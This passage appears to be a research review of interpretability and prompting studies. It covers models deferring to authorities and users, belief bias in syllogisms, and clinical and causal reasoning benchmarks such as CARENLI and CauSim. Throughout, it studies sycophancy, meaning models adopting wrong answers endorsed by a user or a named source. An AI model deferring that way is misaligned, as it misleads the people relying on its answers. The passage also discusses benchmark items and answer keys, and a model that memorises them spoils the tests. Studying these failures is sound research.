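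The two cues differ in position and wording as well as speaker. The source's note came before the question, and the user's claim came after it. According to *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of a prompt to the end made all five models tested more deferential, by up to 9.9 points. The order therefore probably favoured the user, but the source still had the larger effect. The wording is a bigger problem for the comparison, since the user's "pretty sure" is weaker than the source's "verified".

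### Removing one direction and not the other

If models handled all endorsements the same way, removing a direction fitted to sources should also stop them from following users. Kumar and Chopra fitted one direction to source notes and another to user claims, then removed each from both kinds of prompt. As a control, they removed a direction for the model's usual assistant persona. The table shows the change in Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

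| Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 (−74.0 to −64.9) | −16.8 (−23.5 to −10.4) |
| User | −10.8 (−15.7 to −6.1) | −41.6 (−47.0 to −36.3) |
| Assistant persona | 0.0 (−1.7 to +1.7) | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.1) |

Removing each direction mainly affected the model's response to the cue that direction came from. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction cut agreement with sources by 77.5 points but slightly raised agreement with users, so the removal did not simply make the model more accurate.

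This is surprising, because the source and user directions are nearly the same. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and theirs is 0.91 in Qwen3.5 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS. A second two-number example shows how such similar directions can have different effects. Let the first number represent whether anyone has endorsed an answer, and let the second be positive for a source and negative for a user. The source direction is (0.98, 0.20) and the user direction is (0.98, −0.20), so their similarity is 0.92. Suppose a source note shifts the activations by (9.8, 2.0).

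| Operation | What remains of the shift |
|---|---|
| None | (9.8, 2.0) |
| Remove the source direction | (0, 0) |
| Remove the user direction | (0.8, 3.8) |

Removing the user direction deletes nearly all of the shared "someone endorsed this" part but makes the source part larger. If the shared part caused compliance, removing either direction would reduce it. If the small source part caused it, only removing the source direction would, which is roughly what happened. Kumar and Chopra favour this second explanation, but they did not test it by removing the shared part alone.

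The separation is less clear in OLMo-3.1. Removing the source direction cut agreement with users by 37.2 points, slightly more than the 33.8 from removing the user direction. In an appendix test at another layer, the user direction had the larger effect on user claims, so the result depends on the layer. Kumar and Chopra exclude OLMo-2 from their causal claim. At the layer used in their main test, removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with sources by 70.1 points and removing the source direction reduced it by 65.9, so the effect was not clearly specific to the source direction.

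A further experiment by Kumar and Chopra avoids some of these problems. They subtracted the average shift for users from the average shift for sources, removed what the two shared, and added or subtracted the remainder at the cue's tokens. They chose the layer and the size of the change before testing it on 512 new questions per model. Pushing source notes towards "user" made models less likely to favour the wrong answer, by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo-3.1. Pushing user claims towards "source" had an opposite effect of about the same size. The result held for three wordings, at neighbouring layers, and whether the cue came before or after the question.

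This is the study's best evidence that models respond to who makes a claim. However, the direction may also represent expertise or verification, and models may be responding to those rather than to the speaker's identity as such. In the wording used for these figures, the source is "a verified expert source", while the other speaker is only "the user".

### Adding authority to a prompt without a source

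Kumar and Chopra also fitted a general authority direction from notes that endorsed both right and wrong answers, then added it to prompts with no note. In the best setting for each model, this flipped 58.8% of correct answers in OLMo-3.1, 32.7% in GPT-OSS, 19.0% in OLMo-2 and 16.1% in Qwen3.5. Random directions changed the results by no more than two points. Kumar and Chopra conclude that the direction causes the behaviour.

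The direction certainly causes wrong answers, but it is harder to call them deference. The prompt contains no note endorsing the wrong option, so a more deferential model would have nothing to defer to, and the direction was derived equally from notes for right and wrong answers. The direction may instead make the model unable to identify the right answer, in which case it would pick the wrong one of the two options about half the time. Only OLMo-3.1 picks the wrong option more often than that, and it already scored below chance without the direction. A better test would add the direction to prompts that mention an answer without recommending it, and check whether the model picks that answer more often, whether it is right or wrong.

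The results from conversations are open to a similar doubt. Adding the direction in GPT-OSS raised the share of dialogues in which the model gave in to a user's false premise from 39% to 91%. But the scoring counts any failure to reject the premise as giving in, and in the published example the altered model falls into repetitive loops.

Removing the authority direction gives more direct evidence. Qwen3.5 answered that the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus, switched to Saturn when the note endorsed Saturn, and returned to Uranus after the removal. Its error rate on trivia with a misleading note fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. GPT-OSS's rate fell less, from 59.9% to 44.0%. Some recoveries are doubtful. OLMo-3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, the year given in the note, but then added a marker and the correct year, which the scoring software accepted.

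Gemma-4 is the most instructive exception because it shows that a direction can track a cue very well without controlling the model's response to it. Gemma-4 followed the verified source on 62.9% of the questions it had answered correctly, and its activations extended further along the authority direction as the note's wording grew stronger. Yet removing the direction barely changed its answers. Adding it flipped 10.6% of correct answers in one run and 1.7% when Kumar and Chopra repeated the run.

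The percentages also warrant some caution because Kumar and Chopra mostly chose the layer and strength that produced the largest effect, and their intervals do not account for that choice. They got similar rates when they checked several models on separate questions, although some of these checks used different layers from the main experiments.

### Expertise, and an average that does nothing

Mammen and colleagues found that endorsements from physicians sway models more than those from students, then looked for a direction in the models' activations that could explain this effect. They took about 30 questions in each of three fields and wrote correct answers in the styles of people with different levels of expertise, without mentioning the writer's title. In the high-school style, for example, the gene-editing tool CRISPR is "kinda like" find-and-replace in a Word document. They calculated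 the direction by subtracting the average activation for the least expert style from the average for the most expert one.

Subtracting the style-derived direction when a physician endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question raised models' accuracy toward its level without a hint. The researchers also report that adding the direction made endorsements from less expert people more persuasive. They conclude that models have a shared internal representation of expertise, because a direction derived from style also changed how models responded to titles.

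That reading is plausible, but the experiment lacks two important controls. Mammen and colleagues do not report the effect of subtracting a random direction, so we cannot tell how much any disturbance at that layer would help. They also do not report what happens when the physician is right. If subtracting the direction made the model ignore every hint, its accuracy on misleading hints would improve even if the direction had nothing to do with expertise.

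Joswin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, got a result that seems to contradict it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on medical exam questions. For each question, they measured activations just before the model answered, and subtracted the activation without a hint from the one with a physician's wrong hint. Adding this difference to the activation for the same question without the hint flipped 63% to 82% of the answers that the physician's hint had flipped. But the average of the differences across questions flipped at most 7%, no more than a random direction did. They conclude that models have no general "trust more" direction for authority.

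A simpler explanation is that the averaging cancelled out the answers. Suppose the right answer is C and the physician favours B on one question, and the reverse is true on another. The first difference raises B and lowers C, the second does the opposite, and the effects cancel when averaged. Joswin and colleagues measured at the last token and at a fairly late layer, where the activations already reflect the letter the model is about to give. Kumar and Chopra fitted their direction for Qwen3.5 at layer 5 of 64, on the tokens of the endorsed answer. Both findings could be right if the model carries a general signal about the source in early layers and a specific answer in later ones. Averaging separately for each pair of letters would test this explanation.

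Joswin and colleagues also claim that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained classifiers to predict the correct letter from the model's activations on questions without a hint, then applied them to activations on questions with one. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the flipped questions fell from above 90% to about 5%, where chance is 25%. But we would expect the same drop if the classifiers had learned to predict the letter the model was about to give, because that letter is wrong by definition on a flipped question. The correct answer might survive in another form, which a classifier trained on the hinted activations could detect. Gemma also reasoned correctly about the diabetic patient, which suggests that the hint had not erased the relevant knowledge.

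*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports, in contrast, that models agree with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claim, and that they do not represent that expertise internally. Opinions in the first person ("I believe") influenced the models more than the same opinions in the third person ("They believe"). The findings on expertise may conflict because anyone can claim to be an expert, whereas the prompts about physicians and verified sources present the credentials as fact.

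Deference may come from the initial training on text rather than from later training to please users. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo studied models that receive wrong answers from other AI agents. They traced the errors to layers 14 to 18 by swapping activations between runs, and found the same pattern in models that had not had the later training.

None of these experiments tests deference to assertion in the strict sense. The trivia and exam questions set an endorsement against the model's stored knowledge. Even a reader who weighed evidence perfectly would need an internal record of who was speaking, and removing it would change that reader's answers too. Experiments with these directions can therefore show that a model's answer depends on the source, but not that the model gives the source too much weight. To show that, researchers would have to remove a source direction on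 case files such as the one about the heart attack, and check that the model still accepted a physician's word when nothing contradicted it.

### Belief bias in syllogisms

Belief bias, the preference for believable conclusions, is easier to study because logic determines the right answer. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) examined GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to C and B as the next word.

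To find the parts responsible, they ran the model on a normal prompt and on a spoiled one in which the two Bs no longer matched. They then copied activations from the normal run into the spoiled run, one part at a time, to see which ones restored the preference for C. The process they found has three main stages:

- Early parts of the model push it to repeat the first premise, which would give B.
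- Other parts detect that B occurs twice and suppress it.
- Later parts carry C to the end of the prompt.

Performance fell when Kim and colleagues disabled this circuit. When they kept the circuit and disabled the other attention components, performance on letters recovered fully. With words in place of letters, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true. When a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the model also needed other components. They suggest that these components carry knowledge about the world and interfere with the logic.

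The circuit looks like a shortcut. A rule that avoids whichever term appears twice gives the right answer here, but it would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms of argument, so their tests could not have caught this error. They found similar patterns in several other small models, including Llama 3.2 1B.

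In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi looked for directions in the activations of larger models. They asked ten models whether arguments were valid. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5 32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 60.9% of those with a false one. It rejected 98.0% of invalid arguments with a false conclusion but only 67.5% of those with a true one. With a chain of thought, the 60.9% rose to 93.1% and the 67.5% to 86.6%.

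The similarity between a direction for "valid" and a direction for "true" that was fitted on single statements ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, compared with at most 0.17 in absolute value for unrelated pairs of concepts. Adding the direction for "true" changed models' judgements of arguments from invalid to valid. Models in which the two directions were more similar tended to have a stronger bias.

Some of that similarity comes from the method, because Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones. Judging by the accuracies above, about 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5 called valid had true conclusions, against 33% of those it called invalid. The average activations of the two groups would therefore reflect a difference in plausibility even if the model represented validity and truth separately. The steering result avoids this problem because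 the direction for "true" comes from a separate task. That direction may still partly represent approval in general, since "true" and "valid" are both favourable verdicts.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the bias by adding a direction to a model's activations. They computed this direction by taking the average activation when the model judged an argument correctly and subtracting the average when it judged one incorrectly. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding a fixed amount of this direction raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and lowered the bias score from 44.0 to 6.4. It did not help in two of the eight models.

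The bias score also rises when a model prefers one label. The score is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. A model that always answered "valid", regardless of content, would have gaps of 0 and 100 and so would score 50. Llama 3.2 1B, with an accuracy of 58.2% and a score of 44.0, may have been doing nearly this. Valentino and colleagues found that steering one way improved accuracy on valid arguments and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones, which would be consistent with the direction controlling how readily the model answered "valid".

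For the two models that did not respond, the direction of steering was chosen separately for each argument. One version compares the model's activations with those for labelled training arguments, takes a vote among the closest matches on whether the argument is valid, and steers towards the majority answer. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6%. The vote supplies the answer, so the method does not repair the model's reasoning. But it matches arguments using only the model's own activations, so these must separate valid from invalid arguments better than the model's answers do. This is clearer evidence of unused information in a model than the clinical probes provide, because nobody has to point out the flaw in the argument.

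### Time order and cause

These experiments intervene inside models on tasks involving endorsements and syllogisms, and they provide causal evidence that several models depend on a source. The evidence for the post hoc fallacy and the position shortcut is still behavioural, because the studies in earlier sections rely on models' answers and word probabilities.

The same method would suit the item about wounds treated with silver sulfadiazine. Researchers could average a model's activations over texts in which the outcome follows the treatment, subtract the average over texts in which the outcome precedes it, and remove the resulting direction from the activations. Half the texts in each set would have to mention the treatment first, or the direction might reflect the order in which the text mentions the events instead of the order in which they happened.

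If the model then stopped concluding that the cream speeds healing, the order of events had probably contributed to the error. If it continued, another cue, such as the 40% response rate, would be a more likely cause. Two checks would help interpret the result. The model should become worse at identifying which event came first, which would confirm that the removal worked. It should also still accept the claim when the text reports a large randomised trial in which the cream clearly outperformed no treatment. Otherwise, the removal may only have made the model reject all causal claims.

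## Instructions and training that supply the missing rule

Another way to test whether a model can follow a rule but fails to apply it is to state the rule and ask the question again. For the wound item, the rule is that a causal claim needs a comparison group. If the model then answers correctly, it was already able to follow the rule but did not apply it unprompted. The strength of this conclusion depends on what the new instructions contain.

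| Sentence added to the wound item | What a correct answer would then suggest |
|---|---|
| "Decide whether these data show that the cream caused the healing." | The model had the rule and needed to know what kind of question this was |
| "A causal claim needs a comparison group." | The model can apply the rule once someone states it |
| "If there is no comparison group, answer neutral." | The model can follow the rule, or had only misunderstood the labels |
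| "This study has no comparison group." | The model accepts the flaw when someone points it out, as in the knowledge probes |

Only the sentence in the top row leaves the model to supply the rule. Most instructions that researchers have tested state at least part of the rule.

### CARENLI

CARENLI, the system that Jullien and colleagues built for their clinical benchmark, works in four steps:

1. A router reads the premise and hypothesis and picks one of the benchmark's four families.
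2. A solver gets instructions written for that family and produces a label with its reasoning.
3. A verifier checks the reasoning for unsupported facts and for departures from the instructions.
4. If the verifier objects, a refiner revises the reasoning and may change the label.

CARENLI dates from September 2025, but the results below come from the later, 200-item version. Jullien and colleagues ran each of four models four times, comparing CARENLI with plain prompts that give no guidance about the family.

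The epistemic instructions changed how DeepSeek R1 handled the heart attack item. With a plain chain-of-thought prompt, it accepted the physician's diagnosis despite noting the lack of cardiac evidence. With the epistemic instructions, it treated the normal endoscopy as objective evidence, noted that the symptoms fit acid reflux, and pointed out that nobody had run the tests that establish a heart attack. It then rejected the diagnosis as the weaker evidence and answered "contradiction", which matches the answer key.

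The table gives accuracy for the causal and epistemic families.

| Family and model | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | CARENLI, solver only | CARENLI, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, DeepSeek R1 | 27.5% | 36.7% | 38.1% | 43.0% |
| Causal, GPT-5.1 | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.7% | 45.5% |
| Causal, GPT-4.1 | 26.0% | 30.8% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Causal, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 29.5% | 32.8% | 42.8% |
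| Epistemic, DeepSeek R1 | 35.8% | 35.3% | 79.9% | 73.9% |
| Epistemic, GPT-5.1 | 18.0% | 23.6% | 53.6% | 38.0% |
| Epistemic, GPT-4.1 | 26.4% | 26.0% | 85.0% | 82.9% |
| Epistemic, GPT-4o-mini | 8.8% | 7.6% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

Across all four families, mean accuracy rose from about 23% with either plain prompt to 57%. The solver averaged 60.5% when the researchers supplied the correct family instead of relying on the router.

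### What the instructions give away

The causal instructions call for "neutral" when there is no comparison group, while the original template of Jullien and colleagues labels the same items "contradiction". A model can follow the instructions without reasoning about causes, and whether its answer is scored as correct depends on the disputed answer key. The causal scores are therefore weak evidence for or against causal reasoning.

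The epistemic gains are better evidence, because a model can't score high in that family by always giving the same label. A model that learned only to avoid "neutral" and guessed between the other two labels would score about 50%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini are not far above this, but GPT-4.1 and R1 score far above it, so they must have used the content of the items.

Even so, the epistemic instructions reveal a lot about the task. They state that the premise contains conflicting claims, rank laboratory results above clinicians' opinions, and warn against accepting a diagnosis because a clinician made it. The diagnosis asserted in the benchmark's template is always wrong, so a model could do well by always rejecting the physician's diagnosis, which would replace one shortcut with its opposite.

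R1's answer on the heart attack item gives some reason to suspect this. R1 rejected the doctor's diagnosis on the grounds that it conflicted with stronger evidence, but the only test in the premise is an endoscopy, which examines the gullet and stomach rather than the heart. R1 could have answered "neutral" under the instructions. Adding items in which the doctor is right would show whether the instructions teach models to weigh evidence or just to reject doctors' diagnoses.

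The compositional family shows how instructions can mislead a model. In one item, an elderly leukaemia patient receives 120 mg/m² of fludarabine a day for 14 days, and the hypothesis is that the patient will go into remission and live longer. The usual dose is 25 mg/m² a day for five days. With a plain prompt, R1 accepted the hypothesis because fludarabine treats this leukaemia, but with the compositional instructions it identified the overdose. When the researchers supplied the correct family, R1 scored 93.8% on compositional items and GPT-5.1 scored 2.0%.

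GPT-5.1 may have followed the instructions too literally. They call for "neutral" when a condition is unspecified, and the premise does not specify the usual dose. The verifier's instructions add that the reasoning should avoid external facts. The refiner's instructions forbid using guideline rules that are not in the premise, but recognising the overdose requires such a rule.

A simpler control, adding only definitions of the three labels to the plain prompt, would help interpret all of these results. CARENLI's instructions for every family explain when to answer "neutral", and the baselines lack this guidance, so the control would show how much of the 34-point gain comes from explaining the task. In the risk family, GPT-4o-mini went from 11.1% with the direct prompt to 85.8% with CARENLI. A paragraph of instructions is unlikely to have given a small model a new ability, but it could have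 clarified how "risk" is used in the benchmark.

### Routing and checking

The router's mistakes provide an accidental test of whether the right rule matters, because a misrouted item gets instructions for the wrong family. Among causal items, the effect differed greatly between models:

| Model | Causal instructions | Instructions for another family | Chain of thought, all causal items |
|---|---|---|---|
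| GPT-5.1 | 59.5% | 22.0% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.3% | 27.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 42.3% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.1 and R1 apparently needed the causal rule. GPT-4o-mini did equally well with instructions about something else, so its improvement must have come from something the prompts share, such as the guidance on labels. The comparison is imperfect because the misrouted items may be unusual. Testing every item with all four sets of instructions would solve this.

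Jullien and colleagues argue that general scaffolding helps even with the wrong rule, because misrouted items averaged 34.9% accuracy, above both baselines. But that average gives equal weight to every combination of model and family, including one with 100% accuracy that represents only 0.4% of a single model's epistemic items. Elsewhere, the paper reports 21.1% accuracy for misrouted items overall, slightly below the baselines. Neither figure can be fairly compared with the baselines, because most misrouted items come from the compositional and causal families, while the baselines cover all four families equally.

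The verifier and refiner together raised mean accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 56.1% to 56.8%. Jullien and colleagues call the verifier moderately reliable and give its average accuracy as 62.1%, although the scores in their table average 64.6%. If accuracy means accepting correct labels and rejecting incorrect ones, a verifier that accepted every label would have scored 56.1%. On compositional items, where the solver was right only 24% of the time, a verifier that rejected every label would have scored 76%, compared with 47% for the actual verifier.

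The overall change was small, but refinement raised causal accuracy by an average of 6.9 points and lowered epistemic accuracy by about the same amount. GPT-5.1's epistemic score fell from 53.6% to 38.0%. One possible reason is that the refiner changes answers to "neutral" when the verifier rejects them. This would help on causal items if many of them have that label, and hurt on epistemic items, where the original template never uses it. GPT-4.1's 11-point improvement on compositional items doesn't fit this explanation, so testing it would require sorting the wrong answers by label.

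Jullien and colleagues conclude that CARENLI amplifies abilities the models already have, citing a correlation of about 0.54 between baseline accuracy and the size of the gain. They seem to have calculated it from the averages of the four families, which are too few points to mean much. Across the 16 combinations of model and family in their results, the correlation is about −0.3, partly because a model that starts at 90% has little room to improve. Their conclusion may still be right, but examples such as R1's handling of the fludarabine overdose support it better, because there the model used medical knowledge that the instructions did not supply.

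### Prompts and fine-tuning for trial reports

Another study from the same group, *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), compares prompting methods with fine-tuning. It tests GPT-4o-mini and four small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on NLI4CT, a set of statements about real clinical trial reports. The paper appeared in July 2026 as *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Natural Language Inference for Large Language Models* (Jullien, Freitas and colleagues, 2026).

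The five prompts asked respectively for an immediate answer, a chain of thought, a draft followed by self-criticism, reasoning interleaved with checks of the premise, and a translation into logical symbols. Scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a label or overuses it. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.64 with an immediate answer and 0.80 with a chain of thought.

The type of prompt explains up to 44% of the variation in scores that remains after accounting for the model and for fine-tuning. The corresponding figures are 51% for the choice of model and 36% for fine-tuning. The three figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of a single total.

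A prompt can also change which mistakes a model makes. With a self-criticism prompt, GPT-4o-mini found 89% of the cases with the scored label (presumably "entailment"), but only 65% of its answers with that label were correct. With a prompt that used logical symbols, it found 73% of those cases, and 83% of its answers with that label were correct. Much of the difference could come from how readily the model accepts a statement under each prompt.

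GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to training items, and the researchers kept those that reached the right label. They then fine-tuned each small model on 500 solutions in the style of one prompt. F1 rose by 8 to 12 points for the four prompts that ask for reasoning and fell by 2 points when the prompt asked for an immediate answer. The best small model, Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, reached an F1 of 0.729.

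Some of this improvement comes from following the answer format more reliably. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model gave a valid label only 70.6% of the time with the self-criticism prompt, and afterwards every combination exceeded 97%. The models may also have learned NLI4CT's labelling conventions. The dataset has only two labels, entailment and contradiction, and missing evidence sometimes counts as evidence of absence. For example, a statement that a trial has two cohorts is labelled a contradiction if the premise describes one treatment and mentions no separate groups. CARENLI's causal instructions use the opposite convention, so a model trained on NLI4CT could score lower under them even if it reasons equally well.

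The gains carried over to other clinical texts. F1 improved without further training in 24 of 32 combinations of model, prompt and test set, by up to 20 points, and never fell by more than 3 points. One test set was MedNLI, Romanov and Shivade's corpus of patient records, and the other matches patients to clinical trials. Both use different documents and wording from NLI4CT, but both are still medical, and the researchers reduced them to two labels. The study has no category for causal attribution, so it cannot show whether prompting or fine-tuning reduces the post hoc fallacy.

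### Training on causal calculations

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 3,500 questions about invented causal systems. Each question lists the causal links and some probabilities, then asks for one of seven quantities, such as the average effect of a treatment. Some questions use realistic variable names and realistic links, some use realistic names with random links, and others use random four-letter names.

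After brief initial training, the model learned by one of several methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning had it write its own solutions and rewarded it when the final answer was correct. The model trained with the best reinforcement learning method scored 93.5% on CaLM, an existing benchmark with the same kinds of questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4% without such training.

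That comparison overstates the difference in reasoning. In the published example, the variable "appearance" is high with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases of low congestion, high congestion would have made high appearance more likely. High congestion would have made it less likely, but the answer key lists "yes" because the formula subtracts the probabilities in the wrong order for this question. On this type of question, the trained model scored 90% and o3 scored 30%, while o3 scored 84% on average effects. If the test items contain the same reversal, the trained model had learned the answer key's mistake.

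Format and definitions probably account for some of the rest. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0% on four of the seven tasks, which is hard to attribute to poor reasoning alone. The brief initial training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 1.4% to 78.8% on one task, calculating the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its cause.

Three altered versions of the test are more informative. One rephrases the questions, and another removes the sentence that names the quantity to calculate. The third contains only questions that require adjusting for a confounder:

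P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z of the confounder Z

For the useless cold remedy, where severity is the confounder, this calculation gives the 65% recovery rate (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65).

| Model and training | CaLM | Rephrased | Quantity not named | Confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters, no added training | 57.0% | 65.2% | 37.5% | 40.7% |
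| 14 billion parameters, worked solutions | 70.2% | 62.2% | 39.5% | 53.9% |
| 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning (mean of two methods) | 92.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 83.7% |

Removing the name of the quantity from the question comes close to testing whether a model can select a rule unprompted. The model trained on worked solutions lost 30.7 points, so it could often do a calculation but apparently failed to select it when it was needed. After reinforcement learning, the model lost only 3.2 points. This test shows the gap between following a rule and selecting one more clearly than CARENLI does, although removing the name may also have made some questions ambiguous.

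The gains from reinforcement learning therefore mostly remain when questions are rephrased, with a loss of about 7 points. Rephrasing improved the score of the larger, untrained R1, which suggests that the original wording had lowered it. There is less evidence about new domains. Chen and colleagues used invented names and random links, which should discourage reliance on stored knowledge, but every causal test asks for the same seven quantities. The only outside benchmarks cover mathematics, where scores barely changed.

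The questions also describe a closed world with no unmentioned factors, whereas the wound item is difficult because it requires noticing what is missing. The closest test removes two necessary facts from each question and gives the model a special response to use when there is too little information. The best trained model scored 86.5%, compared with 51.9% after only the initial training. But a model that always gave the special response would apparently have scored 100%, so the test also needs to include complete questions.

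### Training on causal programs

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) represents causal systems as short computer programs, so that running a program gives the correct answer to any question about it. Some questions are about interventions, which set a variable to a new value. Others are counterfactual and require first working backwards from the observed outcome. Suppose a program calculates recovery time as a hidden severity, measured in days, minus two days if the patient takes a drug. If a patient who took the drug recovered in five days, the severity must have been seven, so the patient would have needed seven days without the drug.

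The researchers had Qwen2.5-3B attempt questions on programs whose variables have nonsense names, then fine-tuned it on the attempts that gave the correct answer, moving from systems with two variables to systems with eight. They then tested it on new programs with nonsense names and on medical programs, which it had never trained on.

| Model | Nonsense programs | Medical programs |
|---|---|---|
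| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training added 24.5 points on nonsense programs and 12.8 on medical ones, so about half of the gain carried over to the new subject. The trained model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on nonsense programs but remained far behind on medical ones, where even Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model without this training, scored higher. Some of what the trained model learned must have been specific to the nonsense programs. The larger gap on medical programs could also reflect the other models' medical knowledge, which might help them predict how a system behaves.

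The improvement extended to medical systems described in ordinary language. Training on programs worked better for this than training directly on descriptions of nonsense systems, and doing both worked best. Scores also rose on problems from other researchers, including school mathematics problems and small probability networks about lung disease and cancer. These results are better evidence of transfer than those from CauGym, Chen and colleagues' dataset, because both the subject and the form of the question changed. Astorga and colleagues caution that these gains do not guarantee the model has learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere.

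CauSim still supplies every causal rule in the prompt, and the model has to work out the consequences. A report that 8 of 20 wounds closed contains no such rules, and the correct answer is that the report cannot settle whether the cream helped. A model could become excellent at tracing known causes through a program and still answer that the report proves the cream helped. Testing the trained models on the wound item, and on a version that reports a large randomised trial, would show whether the training helps them decide when a causal conclusion is justified.
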